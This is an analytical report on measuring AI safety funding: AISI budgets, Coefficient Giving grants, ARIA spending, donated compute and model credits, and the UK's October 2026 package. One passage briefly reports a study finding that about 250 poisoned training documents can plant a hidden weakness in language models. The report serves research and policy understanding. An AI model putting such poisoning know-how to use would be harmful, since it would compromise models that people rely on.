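Government staff and outside grantees also differ in independence. Ministers decide what AISI is for, and they can change its priorities or move it to another department. When the government broke up DSIT, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". An outside group with several donors is less exposed to one government's decisions and can criticise ministers more freely than civil servants can.

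These reasons justify reporting in-house spending separately, but they only weakly support leaving it out of a total for the field. Grants do not guarantee independence either, especially when one donor provides most of a group's income. Researchers elsewhere can also use and build on some of the work of AISI's staff, who have released Inspect, a platform for testing AI models, as open-source software.

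Excluding the payroll can also make spending appear to fall when researchers move from nonprofits to government. Suppose that 100 researchers, each costing a foundation £146,700 a year, left nonprofits for a government institute. If the foundation did not fund replacements, a total that included only grants would fall by £14.7m. The same 100 people could still be working on the same problems, and at the costs in the example the government would be paying £20.3m a year for them.

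The omission would also make it hard to compare governments' spending. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the American institute's allocation at about $10m a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. The Institute for Progress puts it at $15m, but on either figure the British institute's allocation is several times larger. Both institutes rely heavily on their own staff, so comparing only their grants would miss most of that difference.

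The case for excluding AISI's payroll is strongest when the question is how far independent safety groups still depend on Coefficient Giving. Only the money AISI grants to those groups can reduce that dependence, so only that money should be counted. The payroll matters when the question is how much safety work the British government pays for, because most of that work may happen inside AISI.

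## Multi-year sums and the year they belong to

Employers pay staff month by month, so payroll is easy to assign to a year. Grants and government announcements are harder to assign because funders often promise several years' money at once. The usual solution is to annualise the sum, which means dividing it by the number of years it covers. This requires knowing the period, and the result is useful only if the sum excludes money the funder had already announced.

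### AISI's successive totals

British governments have announced four sums for AISI and the taskforce that preceded it: £100m in 2023, £66m for 2025–26, £240m in the 2025 Spending Review and another £120m in October 2026.

The £100m went to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 and turned into the institute that November. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document, does not divide the money by year. Besides safety research, the taskforce looked for new uses of AI in public services and worked on strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Both functions stayed in the department when the institute took over the safety research. Some of the £100m may therefore have paid for work that had little to do with safety.

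DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The document doesn't state that annual amount, but it implies that the taskforce already had money set aside for 2024–25. If the £100m covered the two financial years from April 2023 to March 2025, it came to £50m a year, but this is an inference.

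DSIT's allocation tables give the AI Security Institute £66m for 2025–26 and £60m for each of the next four years. The institute's website describes the £66m as funding "per financial year", which makes it look like a standing rate. Using that figure for 2026–27 would overstate the year's planned allocation by 10 per cent, before adding any of the October money.

The £240m could easily be divided by the wrong number of years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reported it as part of £2bn for the government's AI action plan but gave no separate period for it. The article did give a three-year period for a different sum, £1.2bn for digital projects. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets for three years, up to 2028–29, and capital budgets for four, up to 2029–30, so the £240m could cover either period. That would be £80m a year over three years, a 21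 per cent rise on the £66m, or £60m a year over four, a 9 per cent cut.

The £240m covers four years, because DSIT funds AISI from its research budget, which counts as capital. The £2bn that includes it also runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine and the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025).

The Spending Review therefore gave AISI its largest total so far but slightly less money per year. Inflation would deepen the cut: if prices rose by 2 per cent a year, the £60m for 2029–30 would buy only what £56.5m bought in 2026–27. The £240m was also only partly a new promise. The previous Conservative government had already said it would fund the institute every year until the end of the decade, and the Labour government set the amount for most of that period.

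HM Treasury described the £120m of October 2026 as "additional", and techUK counted the Budget's AI security money as new, unlike its quantum funding, which techUK said was repackaged. It therefore seems right to add the £120m to the £240m. However, neither source gives a period for it, and nor does Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury could have given one, since the same announcement promises another new body, the AI Economics Institute, £23m "over the next three years". Until a period is known, AISI's annual funding could be any of these:

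| If the £120m covers | Extra per year | AISI's total per year in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30m | £90m |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40m | £100m |
| 2027–28 only | £120m | £180m |

AISI is unlikely to spend the whole £120m in one year, because it has just over 100 technical staff and would struggle to triple its spending for that year alone. The four-year total is more certain than any annual figure. If AISI receives all £120m by March 2030, its planned funding from April 2026 comes to £360m, an average of £90m a year.

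A £120m increase in AISI's budget would not raise public spending on AI safety if the government paid for it by cutting safety research elsewhere. Nothing in the announcement suggests that this happened, but the word "additional" does not rule it out.

As far as the published figures show, the four sums do not overlap, so their £526m total counts no money twice. But they cover about seven financial years, from 2023–24 to 2029–30. Comparing £526m with the $351m that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 would therefore set about seven years of government funding against a single year of philanthropic commitments. The larger packages do overlap with AISI's figures, since the £2bn includes the £240m and the £415m for AI security includes the £120m.

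### Large grants spread over several years

Coefficient Giving's commitments have the same problem, and its size makes the effect larger. If every grant in the $352m it committed in August 2026 ran for three years, the money would pay for about $117m of work a year.

Two of the donor's recent grants have published terms. Coefficient Giving is giving more than $70m to Redwood Research over two years and $68m to Epoch AI over three. Spread evenly, and taking Redwood's grant as exactly $70m, they look like this:

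| $m | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 35.0 | 35.0 | – | 70 |
| Epoch AI | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 68 |
| Both, spread evenly | 57.7 | 57.7 | 22.7 | 138 |
| Both, as commitments | 138.0 | – | – | 138 |

The $138m comes to about $58m a year for two years, then drops to $23m in the third unless Redwood gets a new grant. An annual figure for a group of grants therefore also needs an end date.

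Annualising can also make an increase look larger. Coefficient Giving describes the Epoch grant as more than double its previous four years of support, so that earlier support totalled less than $34m, or under $8.5m a year. The new grant is worth almost $23m a year, at least 2.7 times the earlier rate. This fits the donor's statement that Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, growth that a comparison of totals would understate.

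The $160m for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, has no published period. Spread over two years, it would average $80m a year, about the same as AISI's £60m at $1.30 to the pound. Over five years, it would average $32m. Even if the period were known, dividing the sum evenly would probably be wrong, because a new organisation has to recruit before it can spend much. The same applies to the $10m that Coefficient Giving approved to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving called that grant "initial", so more may follow.

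A simple model shows how far a fast-growing donor's payments can fall behind its promises. Suppose that every grant lasts *n* years and that the donor pays an equal share in each year, starting with the year of the commitment. Its payments in any year are then:

(this year's commitments + those of the previous *n* − 1 years) ÷ *n*

With Coefficient Giving's commitments of $168m for 2024, $351m for 2025 and an expected $1bn for 2026, the model gives these results:

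| If all grants last | Estimated payments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| One year | $1,000m |
| Two years | $676m |
| Three years | $506m |

On the three-year assumption, the donor would pay out only about half of what it committed in 2026. If it made no new grants in 2027, its commitments would fall to zero, but it would still pay out $450m, so most of the field's income from this donor would continue. If a donor's commitments stayed the same every year, payments would eventually equal them whatever the length of the grants. The gap comes from growth, and Coefficient Giving has been growing very quickly.

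A change in the length of grants can distort the trend too. A donor that gives $100m a year in one-year grants might switch to three-year grants for the same recipients. It would then commit $300m in the first year and nothing in the next two, although the recipients would still get $100m every year. A chart of its commitments would show funding tripling and then falling to zero.

Some of Coefficient Giving's increase from $351m to $1bn may come from counting multi-year grants in the year they were made. It has said that it made most of its grants above $20m for global catastrophic risks, which include AI safety, in 2026. Large grants are more likely to cover several years, so a larger share of the 2026 total probably pays for work in later years. This can't explain the whole increase, because Epoch's annual funding has also grown. But without knowing the length of each grant, nobody outside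 the donor can say how much of the increase is a higher annual rate of funding.

There is still a good case for counting commitments in full. A group that knows it has two years' money can offer longer contracts and plan a larger team than it could if the same money arrived as a series of short grants. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to expand, so money they receive now is worth more to them than money that arrives in two years. Commitments are the right figure for judging how secure a group is, but a poor measure of how much research it did this year.

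Under American accounting rules, a nonprofit that receives an unconditional promise of several years' money generally records it as income in the year of the promise. Its income can therefore jump and fall as the donor's commitments do. Its expenses are a better guide to the work it did each year.

### Public money with a stated period

When Canada's government launched its AI safety institute in November 2024, it gave the institute C$50m over five years. That comes to C$10m a year, or a little over US$7m at the exchange rate of the time. The American institute had at most US$10m authorised for 2024–25. Canada's annual amount is smaller than the American figure, though its five-year total, about US$36m, is more than three times as large.

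The average of C$10m a year is only an estimate of spending in any one year, because a new institute is likely to spend less at first, while it recruits, and more later. The stated period prevents the worst mistake, treating C$50m as one year's funding, but it does not show how much the institute spent each year.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a safety programme, Safeguarded AI, to find ways to give mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. ARIA announced £59m for it over four years, or just under £15m a year. The agency can change a programme while it is running, and in 2025–26 it redirected parts of Safeguarded AI towards technical foundations and tools.

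### What ARIA promised and what it spent

ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) lets readers compare a public funder's commitments with its actual spending. The figures cover all of the agency's programmes, most of which are unrelated to AI safety, but they show how quickly a young research funder pays out the money it has committed.

| ARIA, all programmes | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
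|---|---|---|---|
| New funding agreements | £295m | £221m | Down 25 per cent |
| Research and development spending | £16.5m | £128.5m | 7.8 times as much |
| Total spending | £30.7m | £152.3m | 5 times as much |

ARIA's commitments fell by a quarter between 2024–25 and 2025–26, while its outturn grew fivefold. It had signed many of its first large agreements in 2024–25, and the recipients began to spend the money in 2025–26.

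The figures also show how dividing a multi-year sum evenly across its years can mislead. If all of ARIA's agreements lasted four years, the £295m signed in 2024–25 would imply research spending of about £74m in that year, more than four times the actual £16.5m. For 2025–26, the two years of agreements would imply £129m, almost exactly what ARIA spent, though this match is partly luck because the real agreements vary in length. The 2024–25 error is the more useful warning, because a funder that signs agreements late in the year, with teams that have yet to recruit, will pay out very little before the year ends.

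ARIA also reports £514.1m in active agreements at the end of March 2026. This appears to be the agreements' full value, including money ARIA had already spent, because the agreements signed in the two years add up to £516m. Research spending over the same period was £145m. If nearly all of that went on these agreements, about £369m remained to be paid. Counting the full £514.1m as future funding would overstate the remaining amount by about two-fifths.

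ARIA's financial review gives totals for the whole agency, not for Safeguarded AI. As a rough guide, £145m is 28 per cent of £514.1m, and the same share of £59m would be about £17m. Safeguarded AI may have spent more than that because it was one of ARIA's earlier programmes, or less if the change of direction slowed it down. Either way, a table that put the whole £59m in one year would be wrong.

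### Underspends

Parliament set ARIA a spending limit of £183.9m for 2025–26, and ARIA spent £152.2m, 17 per cent less. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to its limit because it wants to be able to expand projects that go well and stop those that don't. By January 2026 it expected to spend about £150m, give or take £15m. That forecast would have given a compiler a much more accurate estimate of spending than the limit.

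If AISI had underspent by the same proportion, it would have spent about £55m of its £66m budget for 2025–26, and using the budget in place of the missing outturn figure would overstate its spending by about £11m. There is no reason to assume the same proportion, however. AISI mostly pays its own staff, so an underspend would be more likely to come from slow hiring than from cancelled projects.

An underspend can also reappear in a later budget. Under a Treasury arrangement called Budget Exchange, a department that expects to underspend can give up money in one year and have its budget raised in the next. DSIT used it for £14.5m of a life sciences manufacturing fund, "to reflect updated cost profile". A compiler who adds the first year's original budget to the second year's increased budget counts the same money twice. Using revised budgets or outturns avoids this.

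Private grants can be delayed in the same way when a recipient hires late and asks for more time. An extension without extra money lowers the annual rate but not the donor's total. If Redwood spent its $70m over three years instead of two, the annual figure would fall from $35m to about $23m.

### Conditions and pledges without a schedule

In 2023, DSIT undertook to fund AISI for the rest of the decade, on the condition that the institute showed it still needed public money at that level. This was a statement of policy with no fixed amount, so it would have been premature to enter five years of funding, from 2025–26 to 2029–30, in a table. The Spending Review later gave a sum and dates, which allowed most of that period to be counted.

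Whether to count a conditional payment depends on who controls the condition. If a grant agreement releases the second year's payment once the recipient submits a routine report, the recipient can plan on receiving it, and counting the full commitment is reasonable. If the payment depends on a research result that may never come, or on a new decision by the funder, only the first payment is secure, and the later ones belong on a separate line until the condition is met.

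The OpenAI Foundation's $25bn pledge has no schedule, so it has no definite annual value. It would average $5bn a year if spread over five years, but only $1bn a year over 25. The foundation said it would give at least $1bn within a year, which is consistent with the slower rate, but it has not promised to continue at that rate. The pledge also covers health, so any annual figure based on the full amount would overstate the foundation's giving to AI safety.

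The foundation's more definite figures are far smaller. By September 2026 it had approved about $750m in grant agreements, roughly 3 per cent of the pledge, and had paid out nearly $200m, less than 1 per cent. These shares are weak evidence of whether the foundation will keep its word, because it never set a date. But they do show that a table with the $25bn in it counts money the foundation only intends to give, and that sum would be far larger than any other funder's.

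### Financial years and exchange rates

Even single-year sums from different funders may cover different periods. The British and Canadian governments' financial years run from April to March. The American federal government's fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Coefficient Giving reports its commitments by calendar year. A table column headed "2026" could contain three different periods, with only April to September in common.

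Steady funding is simple to convert to calendar years. Excluding the October money, a quarter of AISI's 2025–26 allocation plus three-quarters of its 2026–27 allocation gives £61.5m for 2026, which is so close to £60m that the difference hardly matters.

Timing makes a larger difference when a donor commits a lot of money within a few weeks. Suppose the grants behind Coefficient Giving's $352m in August 2026 all ran for three years from 1 September, with equal monthly payments. The donor would pay $39m by the end of December and $68m by the end of the British financial year in March. Counting commitments would include the full $352m under either year-end. Moving the year-end from December to March therefore raises the payments by about three-quarters, while counting commitments instead of payments raises the total at least fivefold.

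A compiler also has to choose an exchange rate. AISI's £240m is worth $300m at $1.25 to the pound and $324m at $1.35, and the $24m difference is slightly more than a year of Epoch's grant. For a sum that runs over several years, a compiler can use the rate on the day of the announcement or convert each year's money at that year's average rate. The announcement-day rate shows what the promise was worth when the funder made it. Yearly average rates are better for comparing what people spent, but they aren't available until each year is over.

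Neither rate shows how much research the money buys. Most of AISI's costs are British salaries and most of Redwood's are American ones, so a dollar converted into pounds may pay for more or less of a researcher's time than it would in the United States. Official research statistics often convert currencies using purchasing power parities, which are based on the prices of similar goods and services in each country. These work for whole economies but are less reliable for AI safety, where a few companies compete for the same researchers across borders and much of the computing is sold at world prices.

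Exchange rates matter less than the period a sum covers. Whether £120m is spent in one year or spread over four changes AISI's annual funding more than any plausible movement in the pound would.

### Separate records for promises and payments

Governments that give foreign aid have faced the same problem for decades. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of major donor governments, collects figures on commitments and disbursements separately. When a donor makes a firm written promise with the money to back it, it reports the full amount as a commitment in that year, however long payment will take, and then reports disbursements as it makes them. The figures cover calendar years, so a government like Britain's has to report its aid for a different 12-month period from the one its budget uses.

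A ministry in a country that receives aid can use commitments to see what donors have promised and disbursements to see what has arrived. A long gap between the two may be normal for a large construction project, or it may mean that the work is in trouble. Adding commitments to disbursements would count the same aid twice.

AI safety funders could follow the same rules with little extra work. The OpenAI Foundation's signed grant agreements would count as commitments and the nearly $200m it had paid as disbursements, while its $25bn would count as neither. ARIA already publishes most of what such a table needs, at least for the agency as a whole.

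AISI's spending is harder to record this way because most of it pays for AISI's own work. A ministry's allocation to one of its own directorates is not a commitment to an outside recipient, and salaries are not grant payments. AISI would need a separate line for in-house spending, showing the budget at the start of the year and actual spending at the end. Its external grants could go in the same two records as other funders' grants.

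A private donor would mainly add the start and end dates of each grant and the amount it paid each year. Epoch's grant would then appear once as a $68m commitment, followed by the payments as Coefficient Giving made them. If Epoch hired faster than planned and drew $30m in its first year, the payment record would show that amount, and readers would not have to assume $22.7m.

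## Computing power, model credits and access supplied without payment

A company's grant to a laboratory for buying computing power appears in a record of commitments and payments, but if the company donates the computing power itself, there is no payment to record. AI safety researchers receive several kinds of non-cash help, including time on publicly owned computers, prepaid use of companies' models and access to models before release. The cost of this help to the giver can be very different from its value to the recipient, and most funding totals include neither.

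### AISI's £1.5bn of computing power

The AI Security Institute has "priority access" to more than £1.5bn of computing power, which covers the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers for AI research, and a separate national supercomputing programme. The £1.5bn is the cost of shared machines that last for years, so adding it to the institute's £66m annual budget would make the institute look almost 24 times as large as it is.

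Some of those machines do not exist yet. In June 2025 the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) described two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, as the first £300m phase of AIRR. In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised over £1bn more for AIRR by 2030 and up to £750m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027. Those sums total about £2bn, and AISI doesn't explain which of them its £1.5bn includes.

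The roadmap guarantees AISI dedicated time on AIRR and lets the institute decide how to use it, but it does not give AISI's share. Without the share, nobody outside government can work out what the access is worth in a year. The calculation itself is simple:

Annual value = share of machine time × (purchase cost ÷ years of life + annual running costs)

Isambard-AI is the best machine to try this on because its costs are public. According to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*, the government paid £225m to build Isambard-AI and will pay another £75m to run it for five years. If the machine lasts five years and is worth nothing afterwards, it costs £45m a year to own and £15m a year to run, or £60m a year in total. The table shows what different shares of the machine would be worth over that lifespan, a shorter one and a longer one.

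| Assumed share of Isambard-AI | Four-year life | Five-year life | Seven-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | £0.7m | £0.6m | £0.5m |
| 5 per cent | £3.6m | £3.0m | £2.4m |
| 10 per cent | £7.1m | £6.0m | £4.7m |
| 20 per cent | £14.3m | £12.0m | £9.4m |

None of these shares is AISI's actual one. The only published share is the 5 per cent for University of Bristol researchers, worth £3m a year if the machine lasts five years. Even a fifth of the machine would be worth less than 1 per cent of £1.5bn a year. AISI may also use other AIRR machines, which would add to its total.

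The running costs are less certain than the purchase price. eeNews Europe's *UK switches on its AI supercomputer* reported that the £225m "covers the next five years", which could mean that it includes running costs. A 10 per cent share would then be worth £4.5m a year instead of £6m. But a separate £15m a year for running costs is plausible. Computer Weekly reports that the machine is housed in a 5-megawatt facility, and electricity alone would cost about £8.8m a year at full power, assuming 20p per kilowatt-hour.

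Researchers apply for time on the machine in GPU hours, each of which is an hour's use of one of its 5,448 AI chips. If every chip ran all year, the machine would supply 47.7 million GPU hours at a cost of about £1.26 each. *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for applications from UK Research and Innovation, offers projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours, which at that rate would cost between £63,000 and £1.8m to provide. The call states that "No funding is provided", so each award would count as zero in a list of cash grants.

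AISI used the machine for a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute of how someone could sabotage a language model by planting text in its training data, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. About 250 malicious documents were enough to create a hidden weakness in models across a wide range of sizes. The university reports the GPU hours for several other projects, including more than half a million for a set of British language models, but not for this one. Half a million hours would come to about £630,000.

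The formula spreads the government's costs across users, but it doesn't measure what other researchers lose. Every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, so reserving an hour for AISI denies it to someone else who wanted it. If the machine stood idle at night, an extra hour then would cost the government little more than the electricity.

The value to AISI could be higher than the formula suggests. At an assumed commercial price of £2.50 per GPU hour, a 10 per cent share would cost almost £12m a year to replace, about twice the £6m in the table. But the share is worth that much to AISI only if it would have bought all those hours. With £12m in cash, it might have preferred to hire researchers and run fewer experiments.

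Britain's spending on AIRR already includes the cost of AISI's share, so a total of all public spending on AI should not count that share again. A total for AI safety alone would normally leave out the supercomputers, so adding AISI's share of their annual cost would make it more complete. A compiler would first need to check that AISI does not already pay for its time out of the £66m.

### Credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

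The AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, is intended to use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Whether that counts as AI safety depends on how broadly the term is defined, but the lab's headline funding figure combines cash and credits. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments", of which only £100m is public money.

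OpenAI is to provide £100m in computing power and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide "up to" £100m in model credits, model access and technical support. The Cabinet Office gives no monetary value for the help it expects from Google DeepMind and from Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology. The £300m therefore includes some contributions in kind at a stated value and leaves others out.

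Press reports often omitted these distinctions. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* listed up to £200m from the companies alongside £100m from the government without mentioning credits. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* stated in its summary that "£200 million will be invested" in the lab, though the article itself explained that the companies were offering credits. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* identified the credits correctly but dropped "up to" from Anthropic's share. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) gave the clearest account, stating that the companies' share was not cash.

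The difference matters because the lab can't pay staff or buy equipment with credits. If it used all the credits on offer, it would consume £2 of AI services for every £1 of public money it spent on everything else. A lab that runs AI systems around the clock might use that much, but this would be unusual for an organisation that also has to test vaccines and treatments.

The £415m that techUK reported for AI security in the October Budget includes the lab's £100m but not the credits. Adding £200m gives £615m, which is close to the government's figure of about £600m for its whole AI package. This is a coincidence, because the package reaches £600m through public spending on other things, such as chip design and investment in British AI companies.

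### What a credit is worth

The simplest way to value credits is at list price, the price the company charges the public. Anyone can check it, and most companies probably use it to calculate the figures they announce. But a customer planning to spend £100m would expect a discount, so the list price overstates what even a willing buyer would pay.

Another method is to measure what the credits cost the company, which depends on how busy its computers are. Giving away time on spare chips costs little beyond electricity, but a company whose chips are all in use has to turn away paying customers or slow its own research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. That suggests credits are costly for Anthropic to provide.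 In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it could end up with equipment poorly suited to its needs, and giving away time on that equipment would cost much less.

Even at list price, the gift is small for a company of Anthropic's size. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, a Reuters report, puts Anthropic's operating expenses in the previous year at more than $12bn. The company's maximum contribution to the lab is about $134m, roughly 1 per cent of those expenses, and the lab may take several years to use it.

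A third figure is how much the recipient would have spent on the same kind of service if it had to pay. People use more of something when it is free, so this figure is often well below the list price of what they used. For example, suppose a company offers a laboratory up to £100m in credits, and the laboratory uses 60 per cent of them. A large customer could get 25 per cent off the list price, and running the models costs the company 40 per cent of the list price. The laboratory would have bought £20m of AI services with its own cash.

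| Value of the invented credits | Whole offer | Credits used |
|---|---|---|
| List price | £100m | £60m |
| Price to a large customer | £75m | £45m |
| Company's cost of running the models | £40m | £24m |
| What the laboratory would have bought | – | £20m |

The announcement would show £100m, although the gift saved the laboratory only £20m. The company's cost lies between the two, but it would be higher if serving the laboratory meant losing other sales.

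Much of the gap comes from the words "up to", which set a ceiling, so the company keeps its promise even if the laboratory uses far less. Credits can also expire, and a laboratory that opens late or recruits slowly may lose some of them. The Biosecurity Lab had no director, site or start date when the government announced it, so it may not use any credits for some time.

Price cuts also complicate the count. Suppose the invented laboratory has £40m of credits left when the company halves its prices. The credits now buy twice as much work, but their recorded value is still £40m. If the laboratory does only the work it had planned, it uses £20m of credits, and the recorded contribution falls although the research is the same. Recording the amount of work done, such as the volume of text the models processed, would avoid this problem but would not help compare one company's models with another's.

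Some models have no ordinary price. OpenAI's contribution includes access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology, through a sponsorship programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the programme as sponsoring "trusted developers" to use the model. When a company restricts a model to users it has vetted, permission to use it may be worth more than the credits. The Cabinet Office's wording doesn't make clear whether the £100m includes the value of that permission.

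NVIDIA values the computing power it is donating to British research at $250m, or $50m a year, and plans to deliver it through British cloud companies. At Isambard-AI's cost of £1.26 per GPU hour, $50m would pay for nearly 30 million hours a year, over 60 per cent of that machine's capacity. At an assumed commercial price of $3 an hour, it would pay for fewer than 17 million. NVIDIA's release gives no number of hours, so researchers can't tell how much computing the $250m represents. The Tribune's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* nonetheless called the donation an "investment" and described most of it as "funding".

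### Access to models before release

AISI's access to unreleased models is even harder to price, because the companies don't sell it and AISI can't get it anywhere else. Computing power can't replace this access, since AISI can run a company's private model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer only if the company hands over the model.

Access to models can matter a great deal without changing any spending figure. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners without first giving AISI a chance to test it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models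 until American officials had examined them.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access and that the arrangement rests on voluntary agreements. Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's annual allocation was the same whether or not it could test Mythos 5.1, so a comparison of budgets would have missed the change in access.

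Parts of the access can be priced. If AISI's tests of a new model used as much computing as £200,000 of credits would buy after release, that would be a reasonable value for the use of the model. The company also spends staff time setting up the tests and answering questions, and it may delay a launch while it fixes what AISI finds. These costs don't measure the value of testing before release. A test that finds a serious weakness at that stage could be worth far more than £200,000 to the public, because a month later criminals might already have discovered it.

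The company also benefits from providing access, because AISI's publicly paid staff look for faults in its product and share what they find, which is work the company might otherwise have to pay for. If a compiler counted the value of the access as a contribution from the company to the government, they would also need to count the value of AISI's testing as a contribution from the government to the company for consistency.

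### Grantees who pay for their computing

Many safety researchers outside government buy computing power with grant money. Part of Coefficient Giving's $351m for 2025 therefore pays for computing power, which AISI can get from a shared public machine.

Suppose a nonprofit and a government team run the same experiment, each with £700,000 in staff costs and 240,000 GPU hours. The nonprofit buys its hours at £2.50 each, while the government team uses Isambard-AI free of charge.

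| The same invented experiment | Nonprofit | Government team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | £700,000 | £700,000 |
| Computing bought | £600,000 | – |
| Spending on record | £1,300,000 | £700,000 |
| Share of Isambard-AI's cost | – | £300,000 |
| Total including the shared machine | £1,300,000 | £1,000,000 |

The nonprofit looks almost twice as expensive on the recorded figures. Adding the government team's share of the public machine's cost halves the gap. The remaining £300,000 reflects the assumed difference between the commercial price and that machine's cost.

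A compiler can't assume that public bodies always get their computing free and that grantees always pay for it. Nonprofits can apply for free time on AIRR or receive credits from companies, while AISI may have to buy some of its computing from commercial suppliers. AISI's Alignment Project, a pooled fund for outside researchers, combines grants with cloud credits.

### What accounting rules require

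Accounting rules for donated goods and services favour the recipient's point of view. Under the reporting code for larger British charities, a charity generally includes donated services and facilities in its income at their value to the charity, meaning the price it would have paid on the open market for something equally useful. It records the same amount as an expense when it uses the service, so the gift raises both reported income and spending but leaves net assets unchanged once the service has been used. The code excludes ordinary volunteers' time because it is too hard to value reliably.

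The Biosecurity Lab will be an independent nonprofit. If it registers as a charity and prepares its accounts under the code, these rules would apply, and it would have to decide what it would have paid for an equally useful service. If a cheaper model could do the job, that figure could be far below list price, and the lab's accounts might never show anything close to £200m in donated credits.

American nonprofits generally record donated goods and the free use of facilities at fair value, which is based on market prices. They include donated services only in certain cases, such as skilled work they would otherwise have had to buy. Since 2021, accounting rules have also required them to show donated goods and services separately from cash and explain how they valued them. Their tax returns, however, leave donated services and the free use of equipment out of income. Someone who takes one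 nonprofit's income from its audited accounts and another's from its tax return may therefore include free computing for the first and omit it for the second.

Public bodies have more freedom to leave free services out of their accounts. A British department that is given a physical asset, such as a server, generally records it at its current value. Free services are less likely to appear, and the international standards for public sector accounts let governments choose whether to record them. Early access to a model would be especially hard to record because it has no market price and the company receives something in return. AISI's accounts could therefore be correct without showing the model access its work depends on.

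### Adding in-kind value to a total

The best reason to include contributions in kind is that experiments on AI models can use a lot of computing power. Leaving out donated computing makes an organisation that receives it look cheaper than one that has to buy its own, as in the invented experiment above. It also encourages a company that wants credit in a table of funders to give £10m in cash rather than computing power that cost it £10m, even if researchers would prefer the computing power.

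The case for listing credits separately is stronger when a comparison is meant to show who pays for the field. Cash can pay for salaries, rent or computing, while credits can buy only one company's services. Companies also choose the values they announce, and a high valuation costs them nothing. If the Biosecurity Lab's £200m in credits went into the same column as its £100m in public money, the companies would appear to provide two-thirds of its funding. If the credits were valued at 40 per cent of list price, the companies' share would fall to 44 per cent, and if the lab also used only half of them, to 29 per cent.

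A total that mixes cash and credits can't be corrected later unless the compiler has kept them apart. A separate line lets readers add the credits at whatever value suits their question. Someone asking what the gift cost OpenAI would use the company's cost, while someone asking how much money the lab saved would use what it would otherwise have bought. For the Biosecurity Lab, the entry would look like this:

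| AI Biosecurity Lab | Amount announced | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| Government cash | £100m, no period given | Not yet reported |
| OpenAI computing power, credits and access | £100m | Not yet reported |
| Anthropic credits, access and support | Up to £100m | Not yet reported |
| Google DeepMind research and possible model access | No value given | Not yet reported |
| Basecamp Research models and expertise | No value given | Not yet reported |

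AISI's entry would need to give the GPU hours AISI used on AIRR and list the models it tested before their release. The formula could convert the hours into pounds, but the list should have no price because any figure would be mostly guesswork.

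## Security and standards work inside government totals

The AI Biosecurity Lab's model credits are hard to value, and its £100m of public money is also hard to classify, because many people would call its work on outbreaks and vaccines health protection, not AI safety. Similar doubts apply to most of the £415m that the British government announced for "AI security" in October 2026, and to spending by the American and European agencies that write AI standards or enforce AI laws.

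### What the October 2026 package contains

Reports put the whole package at either £600m or £700m, mainly because it grew in the days before the Budget. The amounts HM Treasury published on 24 October add up to about £621m, while techUK's list after the Budget on 28 October adds up to about £701m. The extra £80m was for an AI Pathfinder Fund for work across government (£60m) and a scheme that buys research and development from British companies (£20m). Funding for AI security stayed at £415m. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) still gave the earlier total of more than £600m after the Chancellor's speech.

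The other £286m pays for things such as investment in British AI companies, training in chip design and local projects that encourage people to use AI. Koopman's phrase for the full £700m, "AI safety and British tech firms", covers two different kinds of spending. Anyone who recorded the full £700m as AI safety would overstate even the broad AI security figure by more than two-thirds.

The AI security heading also leaves out some relevant money. The procurement scheme gets £80m for projects in health and care and in "AI security, assurance and safe adoption", and HM Treasury did not divide the money between them. Assurance means checking that an AI system works as its maker claims. techUK pointed out that the government's plan for independent assurance has no funding line. A new centre in Manchester to train the government's cyber and AI experts comes under economic growth and has no published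 cost.

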